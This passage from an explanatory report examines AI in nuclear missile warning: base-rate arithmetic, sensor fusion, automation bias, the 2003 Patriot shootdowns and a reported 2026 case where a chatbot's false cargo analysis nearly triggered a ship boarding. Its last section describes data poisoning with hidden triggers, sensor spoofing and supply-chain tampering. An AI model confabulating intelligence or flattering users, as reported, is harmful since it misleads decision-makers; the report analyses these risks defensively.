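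China may be inclined to accept that trade. Horowitz and colleagues write that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, report the same concern in 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Both claims rest on the same 2018 article, so they count as one, older piece of evidence.

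The United States makes a similar tradeoff in its conventional missile defenses. Under the 2011 instruction, commanders in a war zone accept a greater likelihood of false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so soon. Strategic warning, which covers attacks on North America, is supposed to be unambiguous. Both kinds of warning share satellites and, as Peter Hayes points out, some ground stations. Engineers might therefore reuse a classifier tuned for the war zone in strategic warning, where its cutoff would be too low.

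It is hard to predict how well a neural network will perform on inputs unlike its training data. This is a serious problem for early warning, where the case that matters may be an unfamiliar one. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, claiming that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and doubts that they could cope with the fog of war. That claim is too strong, since current models do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do.

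Civilian satellites offer the closest public comparison. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reports that false signals had so far prevented operators from fully automating gas plume detection, even though a false report of a gas leak probably leads to nothing worse than a wasted inspection. The comparison is imperfect because a missile's exhaust is much easier to see than a trace of gas.

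Fire detection is closer to missile warning because both targets are hot. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), programs now in use look for spots that are hotter than their surroundings, then apply hand-written rules to remove sun glint and hot ground. The researchers built a neural network small enough to run on the satellite. One difficulty they list is "extreme class imbalance", meaning that nearly everything the sensor records is not a fire. The imbalance is even greater in missile warning.

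### One signal, several meanings

A classifier's measurements do not include the reason for a launch. A missile produces the same exhaust on a test flight as on its way to a city. Warning centers deal with this partly by keeping lists of planned launches. The 2011 instruction has categories for planned domestic and cooperative launches, including small research rockets that the sensors might detect, though they are not expected to. A list fails if the notice of a launch never arrives, as happened in 1995.

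Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate against a strike it fears. In both cases, crews might move mobile launchers out of their garages and submarines might leave port. More satellites and better image recognition would make analysts more certain that the launchers had moved, but would reveal little about why. Both sides are likely to take such precautions in a crisis, so a program that learned to treat them as signs of attack would be most likely to err when tension was highest.

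An alternative is a program that flags departures from normal behavior and needs no examples of an attack. Horowitz and colleagues think this could help analysts search large amounts of data, but that it could at best indicate that something was outside the norm. In computer security, such anomaly detectors often produce large numbers of false alerts, according to *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*. Much military activity is abnormal during a crisis, so a flag for abnormal activity would be very weak evidence of an attack.

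### Why an accurate sensor can still be wrong about an attack

Even a very accurate sensor is usually wrong when it reports something extremely rare. The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a satellite system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alert on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be on average one attack, which the satellites would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alerts. The chance that an alert is real is therefore about 0.1 percent.

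Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds of an attack after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alert if there is an attack divided by the probability of an alert if there isn't. For these satellites it is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999. Multiplying odds of one in a million by 999 gives odds of about one in 1,000.

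If a radar of the same quality, with errors independent of the satellites' errors, also reports an attack, the odds rise by another factor of 999. They are then roughly even, which means about a 50 percent chance that the attack is real. The two sensors would give a joint false alert only once in about 2,700 years.

If the radar instead gives a false alert in half the cases where the satellites do, its agreement with them is much less informative. The likelihood ratio falls from 999 to about 2, and the chance that the attack is real is about 0.2 percent. The two systems would give a false alert together about once every five and a half years.

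An attack is more likely in a crisis, even before any alert. The table compares a quiet day with a crisis day on which the chance of attack is one in 1,000.

| Sensors reporting an attack | Chance it is real on a quiet day | Chance it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.1% | 50% |
| Satellites and an independent radar | 50% | 99.9% |
| Satellites and a radar that repeats half their false alerts | 0.2% | 67% |

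The crisis column matters most because leaders would be most ready to believe a warning during a crisis. A leader who thought the two sensors were independent would be 99.9 percent sure of an attack. If the sensors actually shared half their false alerts, there would be a one-in-three chance that no missiles were coming.

Nobody knows the real daily chance of an attack, and the false-alert rate would change in a crisis, which brings exercises, missile tests and aircraft flying with their afterburners on. If a crisis made false alerts ten times as common, the 50 percent figure for satellites alone would fall to about 9 percent. The invented false-alert rate is not absurdly high. The satellites in the example give a false alert less than once every two and a half years, whereas faults in NORAD's equipment led to two threat assessment conferences in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined.

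### What a confidence score means

Warning software may attach a confidence score to each alert, such as 95 percent. That score is well calibrated if 95 of every 100 alerts that receive it are real. Scores can be miscalibrated because the program learned from bad examples, or because real targets are much rarer in use than they were in training.

The smoke detector shows how large the second effect can be. In *Characterization of Industrial Smoke Plumes from Remote Sensing Data*, half the test images contained smoke, and the network classified 94.3 percent of the images correctly. It missed 6.6 percent of the images with smoke and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of those without, so about 95 percent of its smoke reports in this test were correct.

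Suppose there were 1,200 images without smoke for every image with it, which is the Space Force's ratio of false alarms to real events. With the same error rates, fewer than 2 percent of the network's reports would be right. Because people had mislabeled some of the test images, the network's actual false-positive rate was probably lower than 4.8 percent, which would make the drop in the share of correct reports smaller, but still very large.

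Engineers can correct for this if they know how common real targets are. They know roughly how common individual missile launches are, so they can adjust the scores and check them against later launches. They cannot do this for a nuclear attack, because checking whether alerts scored at 95 percent are right 95 times in 100 would require a long series of such alerts, most of them followed by a nuclear attack. Any percentage that a program gives for "nuclear attack" therefore depends on someone's assumption about how common such attacks are.

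One partial remedy is to show operators what the sensors measured. In 1983 Petrov's screen displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", but the satellites had only measured a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a display reading "flash" would have been more transparent, though the operator would have had to interpret it. A modern program could likewise report its measurements and how closely they resemble past launches, without converting them into a probability of war. The opacity of neural networks makes even this difficult. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) cites that opacity as a reason a false positive could have devastating consequences.

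Tamburrini (2023) argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* that even an accurate classifier trained on enough data could make mistakes, because its decisions are statistical, and that one mistaken detection could trigger an unjustified use of nuclear weapons. That is correct, but a 46-cent chip or a tired officer can also make rare mistakes. The objection applies to AI specifically only if AI makes such mistakes more often than people and older hardware do, or if it causes separate sensors to make mistakes at the same time.

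### When one program reads both sensors

The second possibility is the main worry about sensor fusion. Engineers can combine satellite and radar data by analyzing each with separate software and comparing the assessments, or by feeding the measurements from both into a single model that produces one assessment.

A single model that combines data from several sensors can be more accurate than separate programs. It might recognize a missile from a faint heat source and a faint radar echo that separate programs would each reject. Richter and Tom acknowledge that sensor fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if one sensor fails and speeds up detection. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised the government until 2021, recommended AI for sensor fusion in nuclear warning. According to Tamburrini, who quotes the commission,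 the aim was to check single-sensor detections and "potentially eliminate false detections."

A perfect fusion model would do the multiplication in the Bayes example correctly and give little weight to a radar that tends to repeat the satellites' errors. But a flawed model can indicate that sensors agree when they don't. Suppose a model has learned from simulations that a radar track almost always follows a bright plume. In the first minutes after an apparent launch, before any missile could have risen above the radar's horizon, the model might give the plume so much weight that the lack of radar data hardly affected its score. The score would then appear to combine satellite and radar evidence, even though all the evidence came from the satellites.

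The model might also accept a weaker radar echo as evidence of a missile where satellites have already reported a launch. This would reduce the chance of missing a real attack, but it could also cause false confirmations. If the satellites mistook a reflection off a cloud for a launch, the model could treat a piece of orbiting debris that the radar software would normally ignore as confirmation. The satellites and the radar would still work on different physical principles, as dual phenomenology requires, but their results would no longer be independent.

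Coverage is often incomplete as well. The 2011 instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately, and gives a system its top rating, green, when it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come. A system rated green can therefore leave up to a quarter of that area uncovered. A fusion program would have to score an event there without one kind of data, and an officer could tell that the data was missing only if the designers had made the program show it.

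Richter and Tom think China may be moving toward this kind of fusion. Researchers linked to its military, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published designs that merge measurements from many sensors to identify ballistic missiles faster. Richter and Tom argue that a merged result can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor.

This is reasonable evidence of what interests Chinese engineers, but weak evidence of how China would decide to launch. Engineering journals are unlikely to publish the rules for confirming an attack, and the same designs would be useful for missile defense, where speed matters more. Richter and Tom say that fusion does not necessarily mean China lacks such a rule, and that the question is hard to judge with high confidence.

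American specialists have a similar concern about their own country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants noted that using AI to combine data from early warning sites may increase the risk of accidental error, although AI could also improve intelligence processing. The summary does not estimate the size of this increase. No public source seems to measure how often satellite and radar errors would coincide in a fused system, so the "half the time" figure in the Bayes example is still an assumption.

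### How a written summary could affect a warning

Large language models could contribute to a false alert even without handling sensor data, because they sometimes produce false information in confident language. This is called confabulation or hallucination. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists it among the problems officials should assess before using AI in early warning or decision support.

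A model can also join true facts incorrectly. For example, one intelligence report might record that two submarines left port, and another that crews at a different base practiced loading missiles. The model might then write in a summary that two submarines loaded missiles and left port. Each half of that sentence has a real source, so a quick check of the sources might seem to confirm it.

In the Bayes example, such a summary would raise officers' estimate of the chance of an attack before the alert arrived. If it led them to mistake an ordinary day for the start of a crisis, they would judge the same satellite alert to be 50 percent likely to be real, instead of the correct 0.1 percent.

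Officials could also count the same intelligence twice if they used software like that requested by the Defense Innovation Unit, which would score sensor data and intelligence reports together. Suppose the software puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent, having already taken a crisis into account. An official who doesn't know that the score includes the crisis might assume that the crisis makes an attack 1,000 times likelier than usual and adjust the score again. This would raise it from 50 percent to 99.9 percent, as much as an independent radar would, without any new evidence.

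Shanahan warns that errors could spread through systems of linked AI models. If one model invents a detail and two others repeat it in their summaries, an analyst may see three reports that appear to agree. Intelligence services have the same problem with rumors, but software can copy an error much faster.

During the Cold War, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN based its assessments on slanted reports. The Soviet leadership had the KGB develop it to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a preemptive strike had become necessary. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. The program's assessments, based on this selected information, then reinforced that belief.

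It is hard to say how often a current language model would make a comparable error. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) described models that confidently produced incorrect information, but much more capable ones have replaced them. In September 2025, Shanahan still judged even the most advanced models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. According to the memo on risk assessment, public tests for confabulation exist, but officials also need tests on data like those the system would handle in use, which may be highly sensitive. The results of such tests would probably stay secret.

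### Can engineers test for these faults?

Developers can test for these errors to a considerable extent. They can run a new program on years of archived satellite data, including data from the nights that produced false alarms. They can also remove the radar data to see whether the program's score falls as it should, or leave one type of missile out of the training examples and then check how the program classifies it. After each failure, they can retrain the program and repeat every earlier test, which is much harder to do with a human crew.

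These tests are weakest on very rare events. If engineers replayed 20 years of data and the program raised no false alert, its true rate could still be as high as one false alert every six or seven years, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The data would also come largely from older satellites and include only the conditions that occurred in those 20 years. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defense software, acknowledges that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect and may be unable to test every uncommon scenario.

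Participants at the 2026 meeting also thought testing was falling behind the development of new uses. They said this was partly because AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations well enough to predict how their systems would behave in them, and policymakers often lack the technical knowledge to write precise rules. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include a testing program specifically for nuclear-related AI.

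Keeping the sensors' channels separate is a stronger safeguard than testing because it does not require anyone to foresee the particular fault. One program would assess the satellite data and another the radar data, and officers would receive both assessments alongside any fused one. Richter and Tom would treat such separate assessments as a sign that China was practicing dual phenomenology. Fusion technology does not prevent this separation, and the extra computing would cost little compared with the satellites.

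Even imperfect separation would help. If the radar in the Bayes example repeated only one in 100 of the satellites' false alerts instead of half, the chance that a joint warning in a crisis was real would rise from 67 percent to 99 percent. To get that benefit, engineers would have to avoid training the two programs on the same flawed simulations and stop the satellites' reports from influencing how the radar software judges an echo.

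If a military completely merges its satellite and radar channels in shared software, the warning officer receives each alert as one verdict with one score. An error in that software would then look the same on the officer's screen as real agreement between the satellites and the radar.

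## Would the people who read the alert catch the error?

A mistaken alert can lead to a launch only if the people who read it fail to catch the error. Officers or leaders recognized the mistake in each of the five best-known false alarms, so it is reasonable to hope that they would also recognize one caused by AI software. No published experiment seems to have tested this with missile-warning crews. The closest evidence comes from pilots, doctors, civil servants and members of the public, from accidents with automated air defenses, and from a reported near miss in American intelligence in 2026.

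### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a warning center, it could lead officers to let a false alert through, or to miss a real attack because the machine raised no alarm.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier et al., 1998) tested professional airline pilots in a flight simulator that displayed a false message about an engine fire. The other instruments showed a healthy engine, but nearly all the pilots shut it down. Some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. A warning officer who expects radar to confirm a satellite alert could likewise honestly report a confirmation that never came. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt personally responsible were more likely to double-check.

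People can also distrust a machine that is right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Missile-warning operators see mistakes constantly. Even if Northrop Grumman's program worked as intended, an operator who dismissed every remaining track would be right more than 99 percent of the time but would miss every real missile. Petrov's distrust of his satellites led him to the right answer in 1983, but it would have misled him if the missiles had been real.

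Relying on software may also weaken people's ability to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Those doctors saw real growths every week, whereas a warning officer will probably never see a nuclear attack. Officers learn what harmless events look like from the false tracks that reach their screens, so software that filters out most of these tracks would give them less practice at recognizing sun glint and forest fires.

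Time pressure makes the error harder to catch. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias and listed workload, task complexity and lack of time among the conditions that affect it. People can read a recommendation in seconds, but to check it they need evidence that did not come from the same program. In missile warning, that may mean waiting for the missile to rise above a radar's horizon.

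In conventional targeting, reviewers are under pressure because they have so many targets to check. GZERO Media (2026) interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson about the Maven Smart System, the AI platform at the center of US military operations. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added, and 5,000 afterward. Manson says commanders are becoming less able to cross-check, although the military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets, they would need more than 100 eight-hour shifts to review one day's list. Warning officers handle far fewer serious alerts, but they can't ask for more time, because a missile's flight time sets the deadline.

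### Experiments with the public, officials and experts

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how they described the adviser's reliability.

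People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and the description of the AI also affected the results.

This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer more likely to accept a bad alert. But the participants were ordinary adults whose mistakes had no consequences, and they had no second sensor or colleague to consult. Missile-warning officers have both, and they know far more about missiles than the participants knew about aircraft, though they may know no more about AI.

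*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,345 Dutch civil servants received advice that conflicted with other information. They were no more likely to follow the advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Two earlier experiments in the same study, with other participants, gave the same result. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that the authorities had used to check childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. Also, a person who trusts software and human experts equally, but trusts both too much, would show no automation bias in this experiment and would still pass on a false alert.

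Radiologists are a closer comparison to warning crews because they search images for rare targets. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from about 80 percent to about 20. Experience helped a great deal, but bad advice still led the most experienced radiologists to misjudge mammograms they would probably have rated correctly without it.

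Research on military officers has mostly measured their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support using AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. That is mildly reassuring, but the trust people report in a survey poorly predicts how they will act when they have five minutes to decide.

Large language models add another problem because they explain their answers in fluent prose. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from the Wharton business school in which people using such models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender." A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' flattery gave users false confidence. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI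 can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to recognize rare exceptions. A false nuclear alert would be such an exception.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People have already died because of automation bias in air defense. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with hand-written rules and fires interceptors. How much humans are involved depends on its mode. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target.

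Among the causes a British military inquiry found were that the classification rules were too broad, the battery lacked communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado did not return the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry said the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

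In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy made nine ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, even a rule that rarely mistook a plane for a missile had thousands of chances to do so.

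These accidents are good evidence that a human crew can fail to stop an automated mistake, even without machine learning. They are weaker evidence about nuclear warning, because a Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming at it has to decide almost alone, whereas an American nuclear alert would pass through NORAD and a conference of senior officers.

Closer human involvement isn't a complete answer either, because people can misread correct data. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis air defense system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, told their captain that it was descending toward them. A Navy investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted their reading of the data.

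### The Chinese ship report of 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes how a false intelligence report led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. The false report was about the ship's cargo and had nothing to do with missile warning, but the article is the most detailed public account of an AI error passing through a military chain of command.

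According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at a US special operations command gave a chatbot intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

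The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have mattered more than the first. CHIP's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, compares it to money laundering. Readers can be suspicious of an answer they know came from a chatbot, but they assume that an analyst has checked a standard intelligence report. Shanahan had warned a year earlier that AI's contribution could go unnoticed in this way.

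Everything public about the incident comes from CNN's unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources said the military had moved toward intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine news report, adds that the ship's name and the exact date are not public.

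Missing information also makes it hard to say how much automation bias contributed. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Perhaps several reviewers read it and trusted it too much, which would be automation bias on their part, or perhaps nobody reviewed it at all.

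US officials have neither confirmed nor denied the account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a Defense Department official who said that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning," and that the department is committed to rigorously verifying all its intelligence.

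Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. All three are senior Democrats on committees that oversee defense or intelligence. Their letter does not independently confirm CNN's account, because it relies on a public report and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", according to the passages quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. No inspector general appears to have published findings by early October 2026.

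One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war." In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), Sam Biddle goes further and suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems exaggerated, because even if the Americans had boarded the ship, extinction would still have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating.

Analysts have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in peacetime, though probably still several steps short of a nuclear crisis.

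AI appears to let analysts make errors faster and in greater numbers. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts used to such tools might trust them too readily. Officials also said that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before the military acts on it. More than 1.3 million personnel have used the Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to Pentagon figures reported by TechRadar. Most of that use is surely routine, but even a very low rate of serious errors could regularly produce false reports. One source told CNN that the ship was not an isolated case.

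The officials who stopped the boarding could have postponed it for a day, while leaders considering launch on warning would have only minutes. But a missile alert has to agree with data from satellites and radars that operate continuously, and NORAD employs people specifically to question it. A report about a ship's cargo may have no such check. The incident is therefore better evidence of how a false summary could prepare leaders to expect an attack than of how they would treat the alert itself.

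### The school in Minab

The American missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026 is a weaker example of an AI error in the Iran war, though people often cite it as one. Reported deaths range from about 120 children to nearly 200 children and adults. The senators' letter mentions public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

Reporting on the investigation points to other causes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators found two central failures: the military missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and its computer systems did not exchange data. Sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) also blamed people. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать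 ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), cites earlier CNN reporting that commanders had disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date.

Air Force Times reported that officials had not explained whether a person had verified the target. If someone did, that person may have been unable to see the note. Even a careful reviewer can check a target, or a missile alert, only against the information the system provides.

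### Is a human in the loop enough?

A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve its output before anything happens. Several governments have promised this for nuclear weapons, and it does protect against software launching them by itself, but it is much less reliable as protection against a false alert. CHIP and Biddle both point out that people were in charge throughout the Chinese ship incident. People asked the question, sent out the report and prepared the operation. A person also stopped the operation, so the safeguard did work, but only at the last opportunity.

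A reviewer acts as another sensor, so the arithmetic from the satellite and radar example applies. On the invented crisis day, an alert from the satellites alone had a 50 percent chance of being real. If a careful officer compares each alert with other evidence and accepts 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones, an accepted alert has a 90 percent chance of being real. If an officer with strong automation bias accepts 99 percent of the real alerts and 90 percent of the false ones, an accepted alert has only about a 52 percent chance of being real. In both cases, a president would hear that an officer had verified the warning.

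The careful officer also dismisses one real attack in ten, so a military that fears missing an attack may prefer the officer who accepts nearly everything. Officers have a similar incentive. Passing on a false alert may cause a frightening quarter of an hour, but suppressing a real one could mean the country loses its missiles. Each officer can sensibly pass a doubtful alert upward and let someone more senior decide, but if everyone does this, the alert may reach the top without any record of their doubts.

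Adding reviewers helps only if they check different things. If three people each have an independent 50 percent chance of catching an error, one error in eight gets past them all, but if they all read the same report and would be fooled by the same passage, half the errors get through. In June 1980, officers had a separate source to check, because they could compare NORAD's faulty messages with separate sensor displays.

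Training can also make crews less likely to catch an error. If they mostly rehearse for attacks that turn out to be real, they get good at responding quickly and learn little about recognizing mistakes. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown criticized Patriot training partly for this reason. The design of the display can help, according to the review by Goddard and colleagues, for example by giving people information instead of a recommendation. But information takes longer to interpret, and there may not be time when real missiles are in the air.

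## How could AI-enabled warning be deliberately tampered with?

An officer can catch most accidental errors by checking an alert against a second source, but an attacker can try to corrupt both sources. Scott Sagan worried that an equipment fault might happen to coincide with a crisis. An attacker could choose to tamper with the system during one.

There seems to be no public record of anyone tampering with a nuclear power's missile-warning system. A state that did so, or discovered that a rival had, would have good reasons to keep it secret. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from attacks on other computer systems and from laboratory research on machine learning.

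### Where interference could enter

An attacker who can alter a machine-learning program's training examples can cause the program to make mistakes later, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned program might become less accurate overall, which its developers would probably notice. It might instead work normally except when a particular feature appears in its input, and ordinary tests would miss that fault unless they happened to include the feature.

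The training data for missile-warning software presumably comes mostly from the military's own sensors and from simulations, so an attacker would need access to government or contractor files to poison it. A language model that summarizes intelligence is more exposed, because developers train such models largely on public web pages, which anyone can write.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or system false signals that look real. It may require no access to the computer, because a false signal can arrive through the sensor. Militaries have used decoys against radar since the Second World War, so the problem predates AI. But a learned classifier may respond to details that people ignore, so a signal that would not fool an experienced officer might fool the software. The main protection is still dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two independent types of sensor that detect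 different physical effects, such as infrared satellites and ground-based radar.

Attackers could also tamper with warning software through the companies that supply it. Contractors such as Northrop Grumman and SciTec write this software, and developers usually build on components that other people wrote. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose product manages computer networks. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates. One was the US Energy Department, which includes the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The department said the code had reached only its business networks.

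Leaders also rely on information from outside the warning system, such as intelligence reports, news and phone calls. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group. Several feared that an adversary could target a president's sources of information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information." One pointed out that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and that a president might assume subordinates had already applied their own judgment to it.

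SIPRI's paper notes that, besides causing wrong outputs, adversaries could extract sensitive data from a military AI model or disable a system at a crucial moment. A warning system that fails in a crisis raises no false alert, but its owner may reasonably suspect sabotage.

The damage an intruder can do depends partly on how the network is built. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that centralizing information processing makes a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, and she associates complexity and entanglement with inadvertent escalation and accidents. In a centralized network where one program merges all satellite and radar data, someone who corrupted that program could falsify the combined result without fooling the satellites or radars themselves.

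### Who would tamper, and why?

A rival planning a nuclear first strike would want the victim's warning system to show nothing. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, hid a much smaller attack in a similar way, showing operators normal readings while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. A false alert would defeat the rival's purpose, because the victim might launch on warning. The rival would then suffer the nuclear attack it had hoped to prevent, and its own missiles might hit empty silos.

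The states with the most capable cyber forces have little reason to provoke a mistaken launch, because they would be its target. Shaw and colleagues list prompting a mistaken retaliation among an attacker's possible aims, but two others on their list make more sense for a rival: making a president doubt reports of a real attack, or doubt that US forces can retaliate. A rival might try to create such doubt with minor false alarms, and misjudge how the victim would react to one.

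A state struggling in a conventional war may want its enemy to fear nuclear use without wanting a nuclear war. In October 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarizes researcher Polina Sinovets's argument that President Vladimir Putin spread the false claim, partly with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI), to justify in advance his own possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon. She thinks he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from southern Kherson. Western governments rejected the accusation, and international inspectors found no evidence for it.

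The actor with the clearest motive to cause a false alert is a third party, such as a terrorist group or a state that would benefit from a war between two others. But such a group would probably lack the means to break into a warning system. The political scientist Jon Lindsay writes in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He adds that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated."

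*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) says that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic fake audio and video of an opponent's leaders. *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (Johnson) warns that proxies and non-state groups could use such material to make states exaggerate a threat.

In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with military action. Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons, as did India, put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant phoning from a Pakistani prison. He needed only a telephone and a convincing impersonation, and voice-cloning software now makes the impersonation much easier.

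Spies and careless insiders could cause an error by accident. According to Lindsay, states have reasons to penetrate a rival's NC3 for intelligence in peacetime and to attack it in wartime. A spy who only wants to read data may still have to alter an old and complicated system, and could break it. An insider can unknowingly let in malicious code. In 2008 someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the code spread to classified networks. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive.

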